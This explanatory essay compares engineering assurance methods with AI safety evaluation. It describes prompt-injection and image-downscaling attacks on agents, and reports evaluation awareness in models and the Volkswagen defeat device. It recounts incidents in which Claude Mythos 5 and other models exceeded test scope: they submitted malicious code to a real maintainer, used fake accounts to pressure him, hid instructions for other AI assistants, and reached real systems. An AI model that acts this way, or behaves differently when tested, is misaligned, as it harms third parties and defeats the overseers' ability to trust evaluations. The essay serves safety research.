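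In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a new address. The harness gives the model the user's request and the email as parts of one sequence of tokens. It usually marks the source of each part, and developers train models to follow instructions only from the user and the developer. But this training produces a tendency, and no mechanism guarantees that the model will treat the email only as data.

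How often such attacks work depends heavily on who designs them. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute reported tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack the testers designed against this model succeeded in 81%. Across five harmful tasks, allowing the attacker 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

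That model dates from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current agents. The jump from 11% to 81% matters more, because the agent was the same in both tests. A low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that an attacker who can study the agent and adapt will also rarely succeed.

### An image the user never saw

The user and the model may also receive different inputs. In August 2025 Trail of Bits showed that an image can look harmless at full size but reveal text when a service shrinks it. Many services shrink large images before passing them to the model, and the user sees only the original.

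If a service shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. Some methods calculate the new pixel mainly from a few of those 16. An attacker can alter just those few, and the alterations will dominate the small version even though a person looking at the full image would hardly notice them. This is aliasing, as in the accelerometers whose filters let fast vibrations through.

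Trail of Bits demonstrated the effect on several Google products that use the Gemini models, and on other products. In one case, hidden text in an image made a Gemini command-line tool send the user's calendar data to someone else. The tool was set to act without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the exact image the model will receive. It also recommends requiring confirmation before sensitive actions, which would help even if the hidden text reached the model.

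### A false reading or a new goal

A controller's command depends on its sensor reading and its goal, and a spoofed sensor changes only the reading. An autopilot with a false altitude reading still steers toward the altitude the pilot set. This can be fatal, but engineers can work out the worst case by checking every possible reading. In a language model, the goal and the data arrive in the same sequence of text, so a false input can change both. An agent asked to summarise emails can start sending them, and the harm can include anything its tools and permissions allow.

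This difference weakens the sensor defences. Text has no physical limits to check against, and a second model that reads the same email may follow the same instruction, just as a second GPS receiver follows the same transmitter. Comparing different kinds of sources still works for facts. An agent can check the bank details in an email against the company's own records, as long as the attacker can't edit those too.

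Some designs try to restore the separation. One model plans from the user's request alone, and another, which has no tools, reads the outside material and returns only the information the plan needs. An injected instruction then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still put a false value into an existing step, which makes the problem more like an ordinary sensor fault. Many useful tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, and these designs make that difficult.

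Developers test agents on inputs they have chosen but make claims about inputs from strangers. They often don't check the assumption that connects the two, such as that new attacks will work no better than old ones or that the model receives the image the user sees. The answer to the third question depends on the kind of input. For shrunken images the analogue is direct, because developers can test on exactly what the model receives and show the same image to the user. For false facts it is direct where an independent record exists and partial elsewhere. For injected instructions it is partial, because limits on an agent's permissions can bound the harm, but nobody can yet define a valid range for text as engineers can for an altitude.

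## Systems that behave differently under test

Ariane 5's guidance software failed on the ground as soon as investigators gave it the flight's real trajectory. A better test would have exposed the fault, because the software responded to the same inputs in the same way whether or not it was being tested. Other systems detect signs of a test and change their behavior, so repeating the test gives a reassuring result every time. The best-known example is a car, but researchers have also built small neural networks that change their behavior depending on the arithmetic of the machine running them.

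### Volkswagen's two calibrations

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the announcement from California's air regulator, CARB, covers four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. There were nearly half a million of them, according to Yacobucci's note for Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015).

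To certify a car, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds and measures the exhaust. The EPA's notice, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, describes a "switch" in the engine software that detected this procedure. The switch used inputs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering wheel position, for example, can help distinguish the test from normal driving because nobody steers the car while its wheels turn on the rollers.

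When the inputs matched the official test, the software used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", and the car met the limits. At all other times, the software used a "road calibration", which made the emission controls less effective. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants.

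### The same cars on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. CARB's laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers. The study did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with high emissions as Volkswagens.

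The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | On rollers (g/km) | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | 0.022, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen B | 0.016, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

Volkswagen A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. Some innocent explanations were easy to rule out. None of the cars reported a fault. The road tests started with a warm engine, which should have made emissions lower than in the official test. When Volkswagen A burned soot off its filter, its emissions rose by 19% to 90%, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

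The measurements still weren't enough to identify the cause. Hills raised emissions in the third car too, and Volkswagen B met the limit on flat highway at a steady speed. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the regulators demanded an explanation and Volkswagen then admitted to a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

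Repeating the official test could not have revealed this. The laboratory tested Volkswagen A twice, and more runs would only have given a more precise figure for the dyno calibration. Clean cars and cars with the switch both pass the official test, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure a pass has no weight as evidence that a car is clean on the road. The researchers could get around the switch without knowing about it, simply by driving in a way that did not match the official schedule.

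The project was also cheap, with an award of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). A week after the notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect additional tests, under ordinary driving conditions, that would look for defeat devices.

### Three claims about evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness when it identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. The term covers three claims that need separate evidence: the model can distinguish tests from real use, it reports that it is being tested, and it behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's software detected tests and behaved differently during them, but gave no sign of doing either.

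*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score is how often it gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real example, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

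The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since found that every model in one study, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could reliably distinguish the study's test scenarios from real use when asked.

A model that can say what an exercise is for may not consider the question unless someone asks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this in simulated hacking challenges that were really tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and stays within its limits. When the researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment. Its written reasoning during the task raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. These figures can't show whether the question prompted the idea or the model had registered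 the test without writing about it.

### When a model says it is in a simulation

Models differ widely in how often they voice suspicion. In the same challenges, another model was inventing the tool results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed this out in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

Models also say this when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which gives a rate of 0.76% for such statements in real use inside the company. That is low, but real sessions vastly outnumber simulated ones. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is simulated, and that a model says so in half of the simulated sessions and in 0.76% of the real ones. The chance that it is right when it says so is

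(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0076) ≈ 6%

The rate also depends on how realistic the test is. Williams and colleagues found that replayed user conversations produced about as much suspicion of being tested as real use did.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

To show that awareness changes conduct, researchers have to alter the awareness and leave the task alone. They can do this inside the model. They record its internal numbers while it reads texts that present a situation as a test, and again while it reads texts that present it as real use. The difference between the averages is called a steering vector:

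v = average(test) − average(real use)

During a later task, researchers subtract a multiple of v from the model's activations at each step. If v represents being in a test, the model should behave more as it would in real use.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to write type hints more often in tests than in real use. Type hints are notes in a program about what kind of data each variable holds. With the steering vector, the model wrote code as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. They had calculated the vector from the model as it was before this training, so a developer could use the method without knowing in advance how a model's behavior changes under test.

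That experiment shows the method can work, but the researchers had built the dependence themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports a test on a released model that nobody had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. Suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. This is better evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, although subtracting a vector can also change other things, such as how the model responds to any contrived story. Both studies used models that are more than a year old.

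### The attack on a real maintainer

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had left internet access on and turned off the developers' hacking safeguards. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Commenting on the first report, the programmer Simon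 Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the model had internet access and its safeguards were off.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident to test whether this mistake caused the attack. If it did, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

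A long task produces more text than a model can take in, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access stood in for the outside world. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, and separately asked the model about the situation.

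After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate is at least 89% at 95% confidence. This count includes preparing and attempting an attack. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition therefore worked far better than facts about the target, but it did not prevent every attack.

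The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that recognized this and attacked would have been right that the target wasn't a real person. But this doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such files. The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because the researchers had no information about the training and relied heavily on what the model wrote.

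Other models had the same gap between answers and conduct. Of the seven models compared, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of them: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Did the newer models improve?

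The researchers next built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
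| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

Some of the low figures don't indicate restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, the explanation in their reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. Opus 4.8 also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. Rates rose with each newer OpenAI model, although Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its output so often included the claim that its surroundings were fake.

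Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, and in their reasoning they mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. They also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Either training made them better behaved, or they behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

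A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test, which happens in a share a of runs, and attacks at a rate r in the others. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) × r

If Mythos 5.1 were as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognise a test, r would still be 60%, and it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to produce the measured rate of 0.3%. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, r would be 3%, which is ten times the measured rate but a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate.

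Awareness alone could therefore explain the drop only under demanding assumptions, and training probably accounts for part of it. The calculation can't show how much, because nobody knows the value of *a*. Written reasoning can understate it, and the runs in which a model misses the signs of a test may also be the ones in which it has the least reason to attack. A developer with access to the weights could suppress the newer models' representation of being in a test and run the 100 challenges again.

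### How much does awareness undermine a test?

AISI warns that a model's awareness of being tested may make AISI's results less reliable, and Williams and colleagues say it can distort risk assessments. However, the suspicion of being tested that a model states in its output is often wrong and sometimes has no effect on its behavior. Mythos 5 kept attacking whether its answers described the maintainer as simulated or real, so those descriptions were a poor guide to its behavior.

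A model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects a test of its alignment, or worse if it thinks its targets are simulated. When Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both models did harm less often than Mythos 5, and did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

A model's belief that no real people are at risk offers little protection if it is often false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model detected that it was in an account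 with "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge" and stopped. The other cases ended worse, and in one of them a package of Claude's code ran on 15 real systems.

Recognising a test therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, its good results are no better evidence of its behaviour in real use than Volkswagen's passes in emissions tests were of its cars' emissions on the road. Misconduct in a recognised simulation is still evidence, because the model may wrongly conclude during real use that it is in a simulation. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated.

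### A written switch and a learned disposition

Volkswagen's switch was software that people designed, with a definite list of inputs and two sets of settings. An investigator with the source code could find the condition, work out exactly when it applied and remove it. The company could also explain what the switch was for.

A model can learn from its training what tests look like and come to behave differently in them without anyone intending it. The weights contain no explicit "if this is a test" condition, and the cues may include anything from an implausible name to a server that responds too neatly. A steering vector is the closest available way to locate the behavior, but it is an average over examples and may not capture every cue. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since Mythos 5's answers had little to do with its conduct.

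The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect, because the defeat device existed to pass a test that the cars would otherwise have failed. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may have no such aim, and Mythos 5's worst behavior occurred while it was treating its targets as part of an exercise. But when behavior depends on whether a system is being tested, the harm to someone relying on the results is the same whether or not the dependence is deliberate.

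The answer to the first of the three questions is yes, because the evidence is about how the model behaves in situations it may recognise as tests, while the claim is about how it behaves in real use. The answer to the second is also yes whenever a developer assumes, without checking, that recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour.

The Volkswagen remedy only partly works for AI. Developers can grade real conversations or replay them in a deployment simulation, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but both methods mainly catch common misconduct. A few drives were enough to expose the Volkswagens because they emitted too much on most journeys. A model might attack a stranger only once in millions of sessions, and developers need to know about that before release. To find such rare behaviour, they depend on simulations, which a capable model may recognise,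 and on suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, which no one has shown to be complete. Regulators could also have the switch that changed the cars' behaviour under test removed, whereas suppressing a model's awareness during a test leaves its disposition to behave differently in the version that users receive.

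## Methods for carrying a guarantee from one layer to the next

An engineer can replace an unchecked step between layers with a proof, an automatic check of each result, or a test. The strongest methods remove the most from the trusted computing base (the parts assumed to be correct), but they also tend to take the most work.

### One theorem from application to processor

Two teams can each prove their own layer correct and still build a system that fails, because they understood the interface between the layers differently. A proof that covers both layers prevents this. Let C be the runs of a processor executing a program, I the runs that the instruction set allows, and A the runs that the specification of the whole system allows. Leaving out the maps between layers, if C ⊆ I and I ⊆ A, then

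C ⊆ A

The conclusion, C ⊆ A, doesn't mention I, the definition of the instruction set. If both proofs succeed, the conclusion holds even if that definition contains a mistake. Nobody has to trust the definition, so it is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

*Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) presented an early stack of this kind from the company Computational Logic. The stack had four verified parts: a gate-level microprocessor design, an assembler, a compiler for a small Pascal-like language, and a simple operating system kernel. But no manufacturer could make the chip, partly because some gates fed more gates than a real circuit can drive. In 1991 Hunt and Bishop Brock verified a new design, the FM9001, which did become a working chip. J Moore adapted the assembler to the FM9001 and verified the assembler again.

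*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) proves a single theorem about a more realistic device, a lightbulb controller that takes commands over Ethernet. The theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team first built the controller from a commercial chip and ordinary C code. They then wrote verified replacements for the hardware and the software, and checked that each replacement worked with the conventional version of the other.

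MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Software* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital". The proof checker, the statement of the theorem and the physical circuit must still be trusted. The proof took a lot of effort for such a small device. Erbsen's *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* describes the wider project as the work of several people over several years.

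A theorem of this kind can also cover timing leaks like the one in Kyber's compiled code. *Granite* (2026) starts with an existing C program for the Salsa20 cipher, compiled with standard tools. A verified analysis confirms in under a second that the machine code runs in constant time. A proof about the processor extends this result to the circuit design, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the definition of the instruction set. The analysis can reject some safe programs.

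### The assumptions behind seL4

The proof of the seL4 kernel covers fewer layers. It runs from security properties down to C code, and on some processors to machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains on trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- correct management of the caches and of address translation
- hardware that works as the formal model predicts
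- devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory
- for the confidentiality proof only, a model that includes every channel through which data could leak

The last assumption is false, as the list itself acknowledges, because the model leaves out timing.

seL4's developers regard the list as a strength, because a reviewer can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. But someone has to examine them for each product. A network card, for example, can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. Gerwin, an seL4 developer, told users on the project's mailing list that they have to validate this assumption for their own systems. It is much easier with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

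### A Unix kernel in 102 days

AI agents have made it much easier to prove many of the things seL4 assumes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching, on a model of an eight-core computer. Its theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It covers the start-up code, the assembly, address translation, devices that write to memory, and power failures.

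Claude Code agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of definitions and proofs for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. It exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. The researchers didn't have to read the proofs, because a small checker verified them.

The researchers did have to read the theorem, which depends on about 4,600 lines of their own definitions and 21,000 lines of the official RISC-V model. A failed proof led them to a bug in that model that let one core restore a memory mapping another core had removed. A mistake in the theorem's statement is harder to notice, because the proof may still succeed. At one stage the theorem about recovery from power failures assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover recovering a user's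 files. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether the work was finished.

The theorem also doesn't show that one process can't learn another's data, or that the system ever produces any output.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks each program it produces. Take this function:

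```
int half(int x) {
  return x / 2;
}
```

Division is slow, so a compiler might compute x / 2 by shifting every bit of x one place to the right, which halves x and rounds down. The validator turns the source and the machine code into formulas and uses a solver to search for a 32-bit x that gives different results. The solver finds x = −1. C division rounds towards zero, so the source gives 0 but the shift gives −1, and the validator rejects the machine code.

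A correct compiler first adds the number's top bit, which is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise:

x = −1: −1 + 1 = 0, which shifts to 0
x = −7: −7 + 1 = −6, which shifts to −3
x = 7: 7 + 0 = 7, which shifts to 3

Now the solver shows that no x gives different results, which covers all 2^32 inputs.

On supported processors, seL4's developers use this method to remove the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base. They rely instead on solvers, which they say provide less assurance than the tool used for the rest of the proof. A validator can also fail to confirm a correct translation if the compiler has rearranged the code too much. seL4's developers have described the check as working at moderate optimisation levels, so the kernel may run more slowly than it could.

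The method also works inside a verified compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé describe how CompCert calls unproved helper programs, such as the one that assigns variables to registers, and can check their answers afterwards.

### Testing a description against the real thing

Proofs and validators need a formal description of each layer, and tests can show whether that description fits the real system. *Escaping the Quicksand*, a 2026 draft by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, recommends writing specifications that a program can use to decide whether any observed behaviour is allowed. Unlike differential testing, this works even when several answers are correct.

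Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their hardware model this way. They ran 77 tests on three reference implementations, including the emulator QEMU, and found 35 discrepancies with the model. Most did not matter to xv6. But the model's disk completed requests in the order it received them, while QEMU's could reorder them, so the researchers had to change the model and repeat part of the proof.

Testing against only one implementation can hide a fault. The developers of xv6 had tested it only on QEMU, which starts with a memory feature switched on. Under the RISC-V specification, the feature starts switched off, and xv6 never switched it on. A proof revealed the fault because its model followed the specification.

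Such tests make an assumption more credible but don't remove it from the trusted computing base. They take little effort once a precise specification exists, but most widely used software doesn't have one. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that a big step towards specifying the main layers of computing would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A program can also check, while it runs, whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold. VeriPhy (2018), a tool by Brandon Bohrer and colleagues, generates these checks from a verified model of a machine and its surroundings, and uses a verified compiler to carry the proof down to machine code.

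Suppose a robot is 0.15 metres from a wall and its software chooses a new speed every 0.1 seconds. The robot can't hit the wall before the next choice if

speed × 0.1 ≤ distance to the wall

An unproved controller proposes 2 metres per second. That would move the robot 0.2 metres, so the check replaces the command with a stop. If the controller later proposes 1 metre per second, the robot should move at most 0.1 metres. If the sensor shows that it moved 0.13 metres, perhaps because the floor slopes, the model no longer describes the robot.

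The first check removes the controller from the trusted computing base, so the controller can be arbitrarily complex. The second detects a false assumption, but only after the robot has moved too far. The program can then try to stop the robot, but stopping is not guaranteed to work. Both checks rely on the sensors. They also reduce performance, since a cautious model will sometimes cause them to stop a robot that was in no danger.

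### Testing the version that ships

The weakest method is to test the exact product that users will receive. Testing can expose a difference between this product and the version engineers analysed, but it proves nothing about untested inputs.

Bhargavan reports that users found some of the bugs in HACL*'s connecting code by running it on types of computer the project had not tested. A bug in libcrux went undetected because it was in fallback code that Bhargavan's modern Arm machines never used. Testing therefore takes more work as the number of platforms grows, and engineers have to repeat it for each release. Cryspen also reruns its proofs whenever someone changes the code.

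### The nearest AI practices

Each of these methods has a counterpart for language models, but none of the counterparts gives the same assurance.

| Engineering method | Nearest AI practice | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the exact bytes of a program | Recording fingerprints of the tested weights, instructions and settings | The fingerprints identify the system but prove nothing about its conduct |
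| Translation validation | Evaluating each quantized or compiled version | An evaluation samples inputs, while a solver can cover all of them |
| Testing against a specification | Comparing inference stacks on the same prompts | Two correct stacks can produce different text, and no specification says which differences are acceptable |
| Run-time checks of assumptions | Monitoring the model in use | Nobody can write most of the assumptions as formulas, and the monitor may be another fallible model |
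| Testing the version that ships | Evaluating on production servers | The service may change within a day, and the model may recognise the test |

Fingerprints are the easiest of these practices to adopt. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that a model came from the training process its developer describes, since nobody can repeat the training and get the same weights. Models also depend on other components in ways that no tool records, such as when a prompt is written for one output format. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects relied on 11,508 software packages with about 392 million lines of code. No AI developer could review that much code, whereas seL4's developers could list their assumptions on one page.

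Official guidance recommends tests that resemble actual use. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for evidence from "conditions similar to deployment". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for tests that match the expected context of use, for instance with equivalent tools and harnesses. Conditions can be "similar" despite a different batch size or a newer harness, and such differences have hidden real faults.

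*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes publishing a separate safety score for each configuration, along with the "number needed to harm". In medicine, this is the number of patients who receive a treatment for each additional one it harms:

number needed to harm = 1 / increase in the failure rate

If a new harness raises the share of unsafe answers from 10% to 14%, it produces one extra unsafe answer for every 25 requests (1/0.04). The proposed scorecard marks a configuration green if its measured safety falls by no more than 2 percentage points. According to the paper, a green mark doesn't establish that the configurations are equally safe. A service with a million requests a day could give 20,000 extra unsafe answers a day and still be green, if its traffic resembled the test.

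### Safety cases with conditions

A safety case is an assurance argument about safety. It can include a list of its assumptions, like seL4's, and a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example assurance case for a company called RobotCorp, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. The case covers the model, RobotCorp's harness, its permissions and the monitoring of the code it generates. It relies on the original model, the internet and the company's other departments without assuring them. RobotCorp can therefore make a claim about its own configuration even though it can't inspect how Google trained the model. The claim depends on the assumption that Google keeps supplying the same model.

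Companies' own documents are often less explicit about their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% for how clearly it stated the assumptions behind its assurance. The framework stated that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't list them. For monitoring, these assumptions might include that the model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning and that the monitor won't collude with the model it watches.

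Evidence for a safety case also goes out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that changes after release invalidate fixed evidence, partly because some abilities are discovered only in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for developers to maintain safety cases for as long as the system is in service.

Deciding which changes invalidate an assurance case is difficult. If a case lapsed whenever the harness changed, a popular coding agent would need a new case twice a day. Proofs have the same problem, because any change to xv6's source alters the compiled kernel. But the proof checker identifies each step that no longer holds, and an agent typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proof. No tool can show which test results a new line in a prompt has invalidated, so a developer has to repeat all the tests or guess which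 ones to repeat.

### Can a proof reach a physical machine?

In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof relates a program to a model and can't show that the model fits the world. For example, in 1960 an American warning system in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. If the specification didn't account for the moon, a proof that the software met it would not have prevented the false alarm.

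James Fetzer went further in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). A proof can settle what an abstract machine does, because the machine follows its rules by definition, but a physical machine follows the laws of physics, and only observation can show that it behaves like the abstract one. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee how a running program would behave.

Defenders of verification replied that they had never promised certainty about physical machines and that a proof conditional on stated assumptions is still worth having. seL4's developers now make both points, writing that "mathematical proof is proof as long as it talks about formal concepts" and that a cosmic ray can defeat it.

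The value of a conditional proof can be put in one line. If the proof is correct, the system can fail only when an assumption is false, so

chance of failure ≤ chance that at least one assumption is false

If a guarantee rests on seven assumptions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most 0.7%. Fetzer was right that this chance can never reach zero, but engineers can lower it by testing the assumptions, which is much easier than testing every possible run.

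Experience with the FM9001 supports the defenders. Matthew Wilding wrote a verified program that plays Nim and ran it on the chip. Nobody had tested the chip, the assembler or the program in the conventional way, but each worked the first time. Wilding wrote that "we would have been surprised if any had not". That confidence depended partly on knowing how reliably factories reproduce a design, which comes from experience and not from proof.

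### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has arisen over proposals to prove AI systems safe. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty.

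Andrew Dickson objected in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that nobody can model or measure the relevant parts of the world, such as human biology, precisely enough for such a proof to rule out the most serious threats. Supporters answer that a world model can include uncertainty and only needs to cover one narrow task. By the inequality above, if a world model has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the proof alone can't justify more than 90% confidence that the system is safe.

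Another objection, that proofs take too much labour, has been weakened considerably by the verification of xv6. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also expect proof to help with code that AI writes, since a small conventional program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But they think precise specifications are missing, even for ordinary software such as C programs.

Dickson's objection about world models is therefore the stronger one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 35 discrepancies in a model of a small computer, and they could run the same tests on reference implementations as often as they liked. No comparable test exists for a model of how people will respond to an AI system's advice.

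Proofs are more promising for the software that confines an AI system. The xv6 theorem shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, so it doesn't require a model of how an AI agent behaves. This protection would not have prevented the incidents in which a configuration mistake let Claude models reach real systems during hacking tests.
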